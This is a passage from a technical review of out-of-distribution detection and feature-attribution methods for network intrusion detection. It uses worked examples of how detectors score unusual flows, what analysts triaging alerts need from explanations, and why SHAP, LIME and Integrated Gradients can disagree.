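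The same gap appears in the two user roles Cherepanov and colleagues describe. Machine-learning experts want to debug and improve the model, so they care most about whether explanations are faithful and stable. Network experts use their knowledge of protocols and applications to judge whether the patterns a model has learned make sense. A triage analyst has similar knowledge to the network expert but a different job. The network expert can spend an afternoon studying a pattern across thousands of flows and then recommend changing the training data, while the analyst has to decide now what to do about a single flow.

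### Two explanations of the same flow

The first explanation of the 1.2 GB upload is a bare list of feature weights. All the figures in both examples are invented.

> This flow's out-of-distribution (OOD) score is 0.94, above the threshold of 0.80. Bytes sent contributed +0.31 to the score, duration +0.27, the ratio of bytes sent to received +0.14, the mean gap between packets +0.06, and maximum packet size −0.02.

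The second contains all six items.

> This office computer sent 1.2 GB on port 443 in one hour to a server it had never contacted before, and received 14 MB. In the past 30 days it never sent more than 50 MB in an hour to any outside server. The upload is also larger than 99.9% of the training flows. It lasted longer than all of them, but the meter used for training cut flows off at 30 minutes and the current one does not, so the duration is probably unimportant. Eleven other office computers sent between 0.7 and 2 GB to the same server this morning. A new backup client would fit all of this. An employee uploading a video would not explain the other computers' uploads, and merged sessions would not explain the rise in the hourly total. Data theft from several computers is still possible. Nobody has yet checked which program opened the connection. The analyst can look it up in the computer's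 logs and ask IT whether the program and the account receiving the data belong to the company's backup service. If either does not, the upload warrants escalation.

Both explanations identify volume as unusual, but the weights do not show whether the number of bytes was high or low. The list does implicitly compare this flow with an average, since its weights add up to 0.76, the difference between this flow's score and an average score of 0.18. However, the analyst cannot tell which flows went into that average.

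A correct list could still waste an analyst's time. Duration has the second-largest weight, so the analyst might well start there, although it reflects a meter setting. The second explanation sets duration aside and uses the hourly total to rule out merged sessions, because merging records changes how the meter divides the traffic but not how much the computer sends in an hour.

The two decimal places also make the weights look more certain than they are, because they come from the detector's arithmetic and don't measure how likely a theft is. The second explanation gives no probability of theft because calculating one would require knowing how often each cause produces a flow like this on this network. Miller's survey suggests that this omission matters little, since people find causes more satisfying than statistics. Words such as "probably" and "still possible" are vague, but they match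 what the evidence supports.

The eleven other computers are perhaps the most useful evidence in the example. They make a single employee's upload an unlikely cause and a software rollout a much more likely one. A list of weights for one flow can include neither these computers nor a suggested check. The suggested check covers the account as well as the program because a thief could use the same backup software to send files to their own account.

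The bare list could still satisfy most of the eight criteria. It may be correct, consistent and continuous, and it is compact. A maintainer might prefer it, because the large weight on duration is a clue that the training data and the current meter have different timeouts. The second explanation is also much harder to produce, because someone has to connect the detector to the computer's history, the meter settings and the records of other flows. A mistake in any of these could make the explanation wrong.

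### Where the demands conflict

The usable explanation takes most of a minute to read, far longer than the NCSA's analysts could have spent on each alert. A common solution is to show a short version first and let the analyst open the rest. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), a study with 24 participants, analysts praised such explanations as "layered, not overwhelming". Layers would also suit people who prefer different amounts of detail, as the analysts in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) did when researchers introduced an AI assistant into their SOC.

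However, layers help only if people open them, and the incident handlers at Sandia rarely did. The first layer therefore must not mislead someone who reads nothing else. For this flow, it might read "1.2 GB to a new server in an hour; previous maximum 50 MB. Eleven other computers did the same. Possibly a new backup client; theft not ruled out. Check with IT." Omitting "theft not ruled out" would make it much easier for an analyst to close the alert too soon.

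Whether an explanation should weigh several causes or recommend an answer is also debatable. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a system that gave people evidence for and against each hypothesis. These people made more accurate decisions and relied on the system less than people who received a recommendation. However, they were slightly more likely to reject correct advice. In triage, an analyst could dismiss a justified warning for the same reason.

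Weighing evidence also takes more effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) recommends it for important decisions where people have time to explore the options. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues for the approach but accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions at scale. Triage in a busy SOC is done at scale, so weighing evidence is realistic only for a detector that seldom raises an alert.

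Correctness can conflict with coherence too. Cherepanov and colleagues trained a model to identify applications in a widely used traffic dataset using only port numbers and the TCP sequence number, a counter that keeps data in order. The model was 93% accurate. A correct explanation of such a model would cite the counter, which has nothing to do with what the application does, and a network expert would rightly find that absurd. A more plausible explanation would hide a shortcut that the maintainers need to know about. The maintainers should see the correct explanation, and the analyst should get a plain warning that the model's reasons are unreliable.

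## How detectors score unfamiliar flows, and what the score leaves out

In the 1.2 GB upload example, the OOD detector gave the flow a score of 0.94, above the threshold of 0.80. All OOD detectors reduce a flow to a score like this, but they calculate it differently, and the method determines which flows they flag. Detectors that measure distance from known traffic have mostly done better in tests than detectors that rely on the classifier's confidence. But at the thresholds researchers usually test, even a good detector would give the analysts of a large network more harmless flags than they could review. The score also can't show why a flow happened, whichever detector produces it.

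### Scores from the classifier's own output

The simplest detector takes the classifier's largest softmax probability and flags the flow if that probability is below a threshold. *TAO-Net* traces the method to Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel, and researchers still use it as a baseline for newer detectors. The method assumes that a classifier will be less confident about traffic it hasn't seen before.

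Classifiers often assign high confidence to unfamiliar flows. For example, if a flow from a new backup client produces logits (raw class scores) of 8 for web browsing, 1 for video and 0 for file transfer, softmax gives browsing a probability of 99.9%, so a confidence threshold doesn't flag the flow as unfamiliar.

*Open-World Darknet Traffic Recognition Under Leave-One-Service-Out Evaluation* (2026) tested a classifier on traffic from darknets, networks that people reach through special software. On Freenet, the classifier's confidence scores for flows from services missing from its training data overlapped almost completely with its scores for flows from services in that data. On Tor, the two sets of scores partly separated, and rejecting low-confidence flows worked better than on Freenet.

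Several detectors try to extract more information from the same probabilities. *NetMamba+* uses their entropy, −Σ *p_j* log *p_j*, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. Monte Carlo dropout runs the classifier several times with random neurons switched off and flags the flow if its probabilities vary too much between runs. ODIN divides the logits by a temperature *T* before applying softmax. With *T* = 20, the 99.9% in the example falls to 42%. This lowers confidence in known traffic too, so ODIN also shifts the flow's features slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's confidence. This shift is meant to raise confidence more for known flows than for unfamiliar ones, widening the gap between them.

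The energy score skips the probabilities and works on the logits directly:

*E*(*x*) = −*T* log Σ exp(*z_k* / *T*)

A higher energy means a less familiar flow. With *T* = 1, logits of 8, 1 and 0 give an energy of −8.0, while logits of −2, −9 and −10 give 2.0. Softmax gives the top class 99.9% in both cases. Energy can therefore flag a flow that fits every class badly, even if it fits one better than the rest. It doesn't help with the backup client, whose logit of 8 for browsing may be as high as that of a real browsing flow.

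### Scores from distance

A distance detector asks how far a flow lies from the training data. It usually measures this in the classifier's embedding, the list of numbers that a neural network computes just before its class scores. The Mahalanobis distance from a class with mean *μ* and covariance matrix *Σ* is

*D*(*x*) = √((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*))

With a single feature, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations between the flow and the class mean. With several features, it uses the covariance matrix to adjust for how much each feature varies and how they vary together. The detector typically uses the distance to the nearest class or to the class the classifier predicted.

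Suppose a detector works directly on two standardised features, duration and bytes sent, where 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average. If the covariance matrix is the identity, which treats the features as uncorrelated, flows with the values (4, 0) and (0, 4) are both √16 = 4 from the mean. The first flow lasted far longer than usual but sent an ordinary amount of data, as a remote-login session left open overnight might. The second sent far more data than usual in an ordinary length of time, which could be a backup or a theft. An analyst would investigate them differently, but they get the same score. An unusually short flow with the values (−4, 0) also gets that score, because squaring removes the sign.

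A more realistic covariance matrix would improve detection, but different flows could still get the same distance. Longer flows tend to send more data, so suppose the two features have a correlation of 0.8. Each original flow's distance then rises to 6.7, while a flow that is both long and large, at (4, 4), gets only 4.2. That is sensible, because a long flow that sends little data breaks the usual pattern. But the two original flows still tie. Although different variances would break this tie, an ellipse of different flows would still share any given distance.

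Embeddings make it even harder to trace a high score back to its cause. Corsini and Yang compressed 20 flow features into two numbers so they could plot them. A flow might lie far to the left on such a plot, but that position has no fixed meaning in bytes or seconds.

Nearest-neighbour detectors don't assume that each class forms a single cloud around its mean. Video traffic, for example, might form one cluster for live streams and another for recorded films, with the mean in the empty space between them. These detectors score a flow by its distance to its *k*-th closest training flow. Corsini and Yang searched only among flows of the predicted class and set *k* to 25. With that *k*, 24 unusual flows in the training data aren't enough to make similar traffic look familiar. A detector called CADE trains its embedding specifically to make such distances informative.

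### Reconstruction error and conformal p-values

Instead of a classifier, some detectors use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a flow record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the record from them. If it trains only on normal traffic, it should rebuild normal flows well and unusual ones badly. The score is the total squared error over all the features, Σ (*x_i* − *x̂_i*)², where *x̂_i* is the rebuilt value of feature *i*. The autoencoder in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) compressed 82 features into 16 numbers. The separate errors indicate which features the network rebuilt badly, but adding them up discards that information.

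A distance of 6.7 and an energy of −8.0 are on different scales, and neither shows how often known traffic scores that high. A conformal p-value measures this by comparing the new flow's score with the scores of a calibration set, a sample of known flows that the detector did not train on. If *m* of the *n* calibration flows score at least as high as the new flow, its p-value is (*m* + 1) / (*n* + 1). For example, if 49 of 9,999 calibration flows score at least that high, the p-value is 50 / 10,000, or 0.005.

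If known traffic keeps the same distribution as the calibration set, no more than 5% of it should get a p-value of 0.05 or below. An engineer can therefore choose in advance how much known traffic to reject. The size of the calibration set limits how low that rate can be, because with *n* calibration flows the smallest possible p-value is 1 / (*n* + 1). A SOC that wants to flag only one known flow in 100,000 needs at least 99,999 calibration flows.

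A p-value of 0.005 means that about 0.5% of known traffic looks at least this unfamiliar to the detector, not that the flow has a 0.5% chance of being harmless. Converting scores to p-values also can't fix a bad detector, because it keeps the flows in the same order. If a new backup client gets a more anomalous score than a data theft, it will also get a lower p-value.

The guarantee also fails when traffic changes. Zaro set thresholds on three classifiers' attack scores so that each would flag 1% of benign traffic. The classifiers flagged 1.4% to 1.6% of benign flows from later in the same recordings. The excess is small, but the recordings covered only five days.

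### Six detectors in 2023

Corsini and Yang compared six detectors on the same neural network classifier: softmax confidence, Monte Carlo dropout, ODIN, Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours, and a score based on distances to class centres. They trained the classifier on benign traffic and three attacks at a time, and set each detector to reject 5% of known traffic. They then measured how much traffic from other attacks each detector flagged.

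The results depended heavily on which three attacks the classifier was trained on. The table shows the share of unfamiliar attack flows that two of the detectors flagged. HOIC and GoldenEye, like Hulk, are flooding tools. A slow-request attack ties up a web server by sending requests very slowly.

| Unfamiliar attack | Detector | Trained on FTP password guessing, Hulk, HOIC | Trained on SSH password guessing, Hulk, another web flood | Trained on GoldenEye, botnet, UDP flood |
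|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow requests | Confidence | 9% | 100% | 0% |
| Slow requests | Nearest neighbours | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| SSH password guessing | Confidence | 50% | In training | 0% |
| SSH password guessing | Nearest neighbours | 100% | In training | 60% |
| Botnet | Confidence | 0% | 0% | In training |
| Botnet | Nearest neighbours | 97% | 99% | In training |

The nearest-neighbour detector usually did better, but it missed almost all the slow requests when the training data included FTP password guessing. The two attacks may look alike on these features, in which case it was correct to score the slow requests as familiar.

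ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector did worse on average than the classifier's confidence alone, even though Corsini and Yang had set aside some attacks to tune them. Researchers had found the reverse with images. Corsini and Yang suspect the cause is the small changes both detectors make to the input. Such changes suit pixels, which all have the same limited range, but flow features mix counts, durations and rates with no fixed upper limit.

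Different detectors missed different attacks, so Corsini and Yang tried combining the detectors. They applied all six to two versions of the classifier and flagged a flow if any of the 12 detector-classifier pairs did. This caught between 93% and 99% of unfamiliar attack traffic, depending on the training attacks, but increased the false alarm rate on benign traffic from 5% to as much as 36%.

These detection rates include attacks recorded on a second network, where the detectors also rejected over 70% of the benign traffic. A detector that rejects most of the traffic on a network will also catch most of the attacks. A company that buys a classifier trained elsewhere could have the same problem from the first day of use.

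### Newer tests of the scoring rule

Since then, the case for scoring flows by distance rather than confidence has become stronger. *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (Sharma, Saini and Behl, 2026) applied four scoring rules to the same embedding, so that only the rule differed. It withheld three applications, including Microsoft Teams, and set every detector to accept 95% of known traffic. Softmax confidence accepted 56% of the flows from the withheld applications, compared with 33% for Mahalanobis distance and 36% for distance to a typical example of each class.

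Energy also accepted 36%, which complicates the paper's conclusion that distance makes the difference. Energy uses the same logits as softmax, so much of the error may arise when softmax turns them into probabilities. The test also has a flaw that would affect all four rules. Each recording in this dataset contains one application, so a detector could score well by detecting a new recording instead of a new application.

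The entropy score in *NetMamba+* reached an AUROC of 0.98, meaning that a randomly chosen unfamiliar flow had a 98% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen known one. Guessing would give 50%. The result is hard to interpret because the known and unfamiliar traffic came from different datasets, so the detector may partly have recognised differences between the networks or the recording equipment.

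In *SAFE-NID*, Matejek, Gehani and colleagues (2025) found a much larger advantage for detectors that use the neural network's internal activations. They classified individual packets, partly because a flow record isn't complete until the flow ends. Their classifier reads up to 1,500 bytes of each packet's payload and some header fields. They trained it repeatedly, leaving out a different type of attack each time, and tested whether a detector could recognise packets from the missing attack.

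The detector uses normalising flows, which are statistical models unrelated to network flows. Separate models for benign and attack traffic learn how probable different patterns of activity are in one of the classifier's hidden layers. The score is the negative logarithm of the probability density under the model for the predicted class, so an improbable pattern gets a high score.

At a threshold that rejected 5% of known packets, this detector caught all the packets from FTP and SSH password guessing and 78% of those from infiltration. Softmax confidence on the same classifier caught 0.2%, 0.2% and 3.4%, respectively. Its AUROC for SSH guessing was 0.19, so the classifier usually assigned higher confidence to the unknown attack than to known traffic. Mahalanobis distance caught 100%, 95% and 71%, nearly matching the more elaborate detector.

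The choice of classifier mattered at least as much. The best results came from a transformer, a type of network common in language models. When Matejek and colleagues replaced it with a convolutional network, the normalising flow caught 4.5% of the FTP packets instead of all of them. A SOC therefore can't assume that a detector with strong published results will work well with its existing classifier. These figures also don't transfer directly to flow records, which contain no payload.

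How an embedding should be trained to support these detectors is less clear. Corsini and Yang found that pulling each class into a tighter cluster helped several detectors, but did not consistently help nearest neighbours. Sharma and colleagues found that removing the training objectives meant to separate classes improved detection, reducing the share of unknown flows accepted from 34% to 25%. They suggest that spreading the known classes apart leaves less empty space for unknown traffic to land in, but they base this on only five versions of one model.

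### Fewer false alarms, fewer detections

AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including ones that no SOC could tolerate. Zaro tested detectors on a corrected version of the 2017 dataset, with the threshold set to allow false alarms on 1% of benign flows. The autoencoder had an average AUROC of 0.90 but caught only 4.6% of attack flows at that threshold. An isolation forest, which scores a flow by how few random splits it takes to separate it from the rest of the data, had an AUROC of 0.88 and caught 10.5%.

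These numbers are compatible because normal traffic includes many odd but harmless flows. An attack can look stranger than 90% of benign traffic and still be less strange than the strangest 1%. A good headline figure can also hide false alarms. *NetVAD* (2026), which presents another detector based on reconstruction error, gives the example of an earlier detector with an F1 score of 0.91 but no published false-alarm rate. The rate calculated from that detector's other results was 16%.

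Rejecting flows with low softmax confidence did better in Zaro's test. With a random forest classifier, it caught 67% of attacks from families missing from training, and with XGBoost, another model built from decision trees, it caught 53%. But these figures also count flows that the classifier labelled as a known attack, which means it detected them as attacks but did not identify them as new.

Chance also affected detection rates. Zaro trained an ordinary attack-or-benign random forest five times, changing only the random sample of flows and the random starting point. The forest caught over 80% of unfamiliar port scans (probes for open services) in two runs and under 26% in the other three, so a single published figure could have come from either group.

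In *Out-Of-Distribution Is Not Magic*, Meiri, Dubin and colleagues examined the threshold directly. They trained a classifier to tell malware from benign traffic by packet direction and size, then added malware from another dataset. Without a detector, accuracy fell from 98% to 73%. They tested two detectors, ODIN and GradBP. GradBP scores a flow by how much the classifier would have to adjust if it were still training on that flow.

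When Meiri and colleagues let ODIN reject 30% of all traffic instead of 10%, it caught 66% of the unknown malware instead of 31%, but it also rejected 18% of known traffic instead of 3%. At the same 30% overall rate, GradBP did better, catching 82% of the unknown malware and rejecting 12% of known traffic. In a second task with eight kinds of benign application, ODIN did better. The researchers conclude that no method is best in every case and that the acceptable rejection rate should guide the choice.

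That seems right, but the reported figures imply that about a quarter of the test traffic was unknown. On a network where unknown traffic is rare, if a detector rejected 30% of all flows, almost all of the rejected flows would be known traffic. At its most accurate setting, ODIN also missed 661 malware samples, and the classifier made the worst kind of mistake on 659 of them by labelling them benign.

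Another option is to make the classifier cope with changed traffic instead of flagging it. In *UniAlign*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy two traffic classifiers lost when conditions changed but the classes stayed the same. Accuracy fell by 29 percentage points for identifying websites when connections used an encryption method missing from training, by 18 points for identifying mobile applications on a different version of Android, and by 5 points for identifying attacks on a different day.

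UniAlign trains a classifier to represent traffic from different conditions in similar ways, and averages several versions of the model from a stable stretch of training. This raised accuracy under changed conditions by 1.9 points on average, a relative gain of 2.5%, but recovered only about a tenth of the accuracy lost when conditions changed. Wang and colleagues suggest that OOD detectors could work well on its embeddings, but they did not test this. The classifier still makes so many mistakes on altered traffic that its predictions need some kind of warning, even when the traffic belongs to a class it was trained on.

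### Ten million flows a day

A threshold that rejects 5% of known traffic sounds strict until one applies it to a large network. Suppose a network carries 10 million flows a day, including 100 from a new kind of attack, and the detector catches 90 of those. It also flags 5% of everything else, or about 500,000 flows. The share of flags that are attacks is

90 / (90 + 500,000) ≈ 0.018%

This is about one in 5,600. At ten minutes per flag, checking them all would take over 80,000 hours, or a day's work for more than 10,000 analysts. The detector does well by benchmark standards, but analysts can't use its output as a list of alerts.

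Even if the detector caught all 100 attack flows, the share of flags that are attacks would rise only to 0.02%. Reducing false alarms would help far more, but for half the flags to be attacks, the detector could raise only about 90 false alarms a day, or nine per million flows. That rate is more than 5,000 times lower than the usual 5%, and Zaro's autoencoder missed over 95% of attack flows even at 1%.

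The same effect appears on a smaller scale in the test data for SAFE-NID, which contained 1,624 known packets for every packet of FTP password guessing. The detector caught every attack packet, but rejecting 5% of the known packets produces about 81 false alarms for each attack packet. Only 1.2% of the flags would be correct, even though the AUROC was 0.99.

The calculation somewhat understates the value of OOD detectors, because flags on harmless new applications can still help whoever maintains the classifier. Nobody would have to read the flags one at a time either. A single software update might cause thousands of them, and an alarm that monitors scores over a time window could report them together. But the score alone isn't enough to group flags by cause, because flows with entirely different causes can get the same score.

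### What the number leaves out

An analyst looking at a score of 0.94 for the 1.2 GB upload can't tell whether the flow was unusually large or unusually small. The detector's input features contained this information, but squaring and adding the deviations removed it. The analyst also can't tell from the score whether the detector compared the upload with the average file transfer, the 25th most similar flow or a calibration set.

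A tool could recover what the score omits, because the feature values and the training data still exist. For example, it could report that the flow sent far more data than any known file transfer. This might not be easy, especially if the detector works on an embedding.

A detector's score does not necessarily reveal what caused a flow. If a backup client and a thief each send 1.2 GB over port 443 in an hour, with the same packet sizes and timing, their flow records are identical. Every detector that works only from those records must give both flows the same score, and any explanation derived only from the detector and the record must also be the same. A richer record would separate some such pairs. For example, the destination address might distinguish the company's backup server from an unknown one.

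Intent is even further out of reach, because an employee can make exactly the same transfer with or without a manager's permission.

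## Which features drove the output: attribution methods and their limits

The list of weights for the 1.2 GB upload, with +0.31 for bytes sent and +0.27 for duration, is an example of feature attribution. Well-known methods for producing such lists include SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients. They can explain an OOD verdict only if they are applied to the detector's score, but much of the research on network traffic applies them to the classifier's label. Even when applied to the detector's score, different methods can give contradictory results for the same flow. Their best-supported use is helping maintainers discover that a model relies on the wrong features, which is valuable but tells an analyst little about a particular flow.

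### Three methods on one flow

The detector in the earlier example scores flows by Mahalanobis distance on two standardised features, duration and bytes sent, which have a correlation of 0.8. A new flow's duration is 4 standard deviations above average and its bytes sent are 2 above. The flow's score is 4.47, and an attribution method has to divide that score between the two features.

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings according to what each player adds. Here the players are features and the winnings are the score. SHAP needs a baseline to supply a value for any feature that is "absent", and in this example the baseline is the average flow. The detector scores every combination:

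| Duration | Bytes sent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 0 |
| Actual | Average | 6.67 |
| Average | Actual | 3.33 |
| Actual | Actual | 4.47 |

SHAP then adds the features in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the score. Duration raises the score by 6.67 if it is added first and by 1.14 (from 3.33 to 4.47) if it is added second, for an average of 3.90. Bytes sent raises the score by 3.33 if it is added first but lowers it by 2.20 if it is added second, for an average of 0.57. The two averages add up to 4.47, the difference between this flow's score and the baseline's.

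For *d* features, the contribution of feature *i* is

*φ_i* = Σ_*S* [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the score when the features in *S* have their actual values and the rest have baseline values. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With 20 features there are over a million combinations, so software usually samples them or uses a faster method designed for one type of model.

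LIME makes many altered copies of the flow, gets the model's output for each, and gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. It then fits a simple model *g*, usually a linear one, by minimising

*L*(*f*, *g*, *π_x*) + *Ω*(*g*)

where *L* measures how badly *g* matches the real model *f* near the flow, *π_x* supplies the weights and *Ω* penalises complexity. The coefficients of *g* are the explanation. If the alterations are very small, they approach the slope of the score at that point, which here is 1.49 for duration and −0.75 for bytes sent. Sending slightly more data would therefore have lowered the score, because long flows usually do send more.

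Integrated Gradients starts at the baseline *x*′ and moves in a straight line to the actual flow *x*. Along the way it measures how steeply the score changes with each feature, and it adds up the results:

*IG_i* = (*x_i* − *x′_i*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x_i* d*α*

This method needs a model with gradients, such as a neural network, so it doesn't work on a decision tree. In the example, it attributes 5.96 to duration and −1.49 to bytes sent, which again add up to 4.47.

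| Method | Duration | Bytes sent |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 3.90 | 0.57 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5.96 | −1.49 |
| LIME, with tiny alterations | 1.49 | −0.75 |

An analyst who saw only the SHAP result would conclude that the volume made this flow look more unusual, but the other two results imply the opposite. The arithmetic is right in all three. The results differ because SHAP's calculation includes a flow of average length that sends this much data, which would be odd, and the other methods leave that flow out.

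Changes that don't affect detection can also change the explanation. A detector that used the squared distance would flag the same flows, given a matching threshold. But SHAP would then give bytes sent an attribution of −6.67 out of a total of 20, so the attribution's sign would flip too.

### The predicted class and the OOD score

A classifier and an OOD detector compute different things, so a correct explanation of one can be irrelevant to the other. Suppose the classifier labels any flow with an average packet size above 1,000 bytes as a file transfer and ignores everything else. For the flow in the example, SHAP would attribute the label entirely to packet size and not to duration. That attribution is faithful to the classifier, but the flow's packet size is ordinary and the detector doesn't use it.

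If a tool showed this explanation next to the OOD flag, an analyst could easily mistake packet size for the unusual feature. The usual fidelity tests would not catch this error, because they compare the explanation with the classifier, and it describes the classifier correctly.

The problem remains when the detector computes its score from the classifier's own outputs. *Concept-based Explanations for Out-Of-Distribution Detectors* (2022) studied image models, including one with an energy detector. The paper used Shapley values to rank concepts, such as visible features of a dog, by how much they explained the detector's decisions. Concepts that explained the classifier well did not necessarily explain the detector.

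Class attributions may also behave strangely on unfamiliar inputs. *GAIA* (2023) uses abnormal attributions to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. If network classifiers behave the same way, their class attributions will be most erratic on the flows flagged as OOD for an analyst.

SHAP and LIME need only a function that returns a number, so an engineer can easily choose the right target by giving them the detector's score instead of a class probability. For a distance-based detector, another option is to compare the flow directly with the nearest known flows.

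### What goes wrong far from the training data

SHAP and LIME explain a model's output by altering the flow and measuring how the output changes, but many of the altered flows could not exist. Suppose SHAP replaces the packet count of a 1.2 GB upload with 10, the count from a short web request, but leaves the byte count unchanged. The average packet would then be 120 MB, even though the record still lists a maximum packet size of 1,500 bytes. A detector would probably score this record as far out of distribution, and SHAP would use that score in its explanation of the real upload.

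*XNIDS* (Wei, Li and colleagues) traces this to the assumption, shared by LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, that features are independent. Packet fields depend on one another in complicated ways. For example, a packet that uses TCP can't also use UDP, and a TCP source port means nothing without TCP. LEMNA, an earlier explanation method for security models, instead assumes that neighbouring features contribute similarly, which fails here because TCP and UDP fields can be adjacent.

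*Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) sets a strict standard for altered inputs. An attribution is valid only if the data distribution supports it, and the paper assumes that the example being explained also comes from that distribution. By this standard, no attribution for an OOD flow's class label is valid. That seems harsh but broadly right, since training never tested the classifier on such flows. The objection is weaker against attributions for the OOD score, because a detector is meant to score flows far from the training data. Impossible flows are still a problem, because analysts can learn little about real traffic from a detector's response to a self-contradictory record.

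Correlated features can make attributions unreliable even without impossible flows. In bulk transfers, packet count and byte count carry nearly the same information. If one detector relied on packet count and another on byte count, they might give almost identical scores to every real transfer, yet their attributions would highlight different features. Retraining a single detector could also shift its reliance from one feature to the other, so an analyst might see a new explanation for the weekly backup even though the backup hadn't changed.

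Attribution methods can also hide an important cause by splitting its contribution among correlated features. If ten packet-size statistics share a contribution of 0.40 equally, each gets 0.04. Duration, with 0.10, then ranks first even though packet size as a whole contributes four times as much.

Wei and colleagues address this by grouping related features. Their method fits a linear model near the input, as LIME does, but penalises the model for using many groups and many features within a group. It also uses earlier traffic, because many detectors' outputs for a packet depend partly on what came before it. In their datasets, 26% to 36% of anomalous inputs did not contain enough information on their own for a meaningful explanation.

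However, a feature can belong to more than one natural group. Bytes sent per second, for example, concerns both volume and timing. *Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kumar and Thing, 2026) allows groups to overlap and then translates the results into terms that analysts use. Its method beat the one from Wei and colleagues on measures that account for groups and overlaps, which is unsurprising because it was built to handle them. The two performed about the same on measures that treat each feature separately. The translation step may matter more to analysts, given that the incident handlers at Sandia had trouble understanding names like "pdf text keyword view".

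The choice of baseline also causes disagreement. If the baseline in the two-feature example were a remote-login session left open overnight, with the same long duration but average bytes, the baseline's score would be 6.67. SHAP would then attribute zero to duration, because the two flows do not differ in duration, and −2.20 to bytes sent. The flow and the detector are unchanged, but the explanation now leaves out the long duration, which was probably the main oddity. An engineer who accepts the software's default baseline may not realise that this is a choice of reference.

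Setting a feature to zero is often a poor way to test its importance in network data. Zero packets or a missing flag can be normal, so the test could make an important feature appear not to matter. Wei and colleagues altered the important features of benign inputs in two ways. Setting them to zero made 3% to 8% of the inputs look anomalous, depending on the detector, while replacing them with values from the nearest anomalous input made 22% to 28% look anomalous.

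### How the methods perform on network data

The tests by Wei and colleagues are the most relevant to OOD scores because one of their four detectors, Kitsune, scores traffic by reconstruction error. They removed the features that each explanation ranked highest and measured how quickly the detector's accuracy fell, with a faster fall meaning that the explanation had ranked important features highly. On a summary measure where lower is better, their own method scored 0.32 on Kitsune, compared with 0.51 for LIME, 0.61 for Integrated Gradients and 0.64 for SHAP.

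When each method was run repeatedly on the same input, only 56% of SHAP's top features and 42% of LIME's stayed on the list in every run, compared with 85% for the paper's own method. SHAP and LIME both rely on random samples, so some variation is normal, but this much would be hard to defend in a SOC because an analyst who reopened an alert might find different reasons for it. Integrated Gradients avoids the problem because it doesn't use random sampling.

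Some of the explanations from Wei and colleagues would make sense to an analyst. For a scan meant to identify operating systems, their method picked out three protocols that computers use to find one another on a local network. That fits the attack, in which the attacker tries several protocols in search of weaknesses. The attribution helped because network experts already know what the protocol names mean.

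Wei and colleagues also used explanations to sort false alarms by cause. One cause was harmless traffic that the detector had not seen before. An OOD detector flags the same kind of traffic when a company installs a new application. They describe this as the most common error of such systems, although it accounted for only 35,676 of about 219,000 false alarms in their results. The explanations helped the researchers decide what to fix, and retraining on additional data reduced these false alarms to 1,192.

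Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, used data from a working SOC at Tallinn University of Technology. They trained a neural network to classify groups of alerts as "important" or "irrelevant", and it classified over 99% of them correctly. Its inputs were features of alerts, such as how many times a day a detection rule fired, rather than features of flows. The researchers then explained 2,000 of its decisions with the three methods above and with DeepLIFT, and compared the results. DeepLIFT compares activity inside the network with its activity on a reference input and traces the differences back to the features.

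| Method | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) | Share of the analysts' five features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 0.001 | 68% |
| LIME | 0.42 | 0.362 | 53% |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 0.025 | 47% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.177 | 34% |

Faithfulness here is the correlation between the weight an explanation gives to random sets of features and how much the output changes when those features are replaced with baseline values. Sensitivity is the largest difference between an alert's explanation and those of its close neighbours. For the last column, the SOC's analysts had chosen the five features they considered most useful for judging an alert.

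DeepLIFT did best on all three measures, but the faithfulness test shares some weaknesses with the methods it evaluates. Replacing features with baseline values can create impossible alerts, and it may favour methods that make similar comparisons with a reference. Agreement with analysts is also a doubtful measure of an explanation's accuracy, because if the network had learned a spurious pattern, a correct explanation would have matched the analysts' views less closely than a false but plausible one.

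Two of the five features the analysts chose record whether another program classified the alert group as an outlier and how closely the group resembled others. So these analysts found unfamiliarity useful, but alongside other facts such as which rule had fired and how often.

Ponraj, Durairajan and Wang (2025), in *Building Transparency in Deep Learning-Powered Network Traffic Classification*, explain classifiers that read raw bytes. Their tool, Traffic-Explainer, learns a mask that hides as much of the input as possible while keeping the classifier's prediction the same. On a dataset of traffic sent without a virtual private network (VPN), the classifier kept its original prediction 96% of the time when it saw only the 10% of bytes that the tool ranked highest, compared with 86% when LIME chose the bytes.

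The comparison with SHAP is less trustworthy. SHAP's results are identical whether the researchers kept 1%, 5% or 10% of the bytes, and removing the bytes it ranked highest changed no predictions on any of four datasets. Bytes picked at random did better in most of those tests. Something probably went wrong with the SHAP runs, so they aren't evidence that SHAP is a poor method. LIME beat Traffic-Explainer on some measures at the 1% level on Tor traffic.

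Traffic-Explainer explains the class the model predicted. If the classifier had to label a new backup client's flow and chose video, the tool would look for the bytes that make the flow seem most like video. An analyst wants to know nearly the opposite about an OOD flow, which is how it differs from the known classes. The output is also hard to use because it scores the importance of bytes, and few analysts could say what a particular byte implies about an encrypted connection.

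### Shortcuts that explanations have exposed

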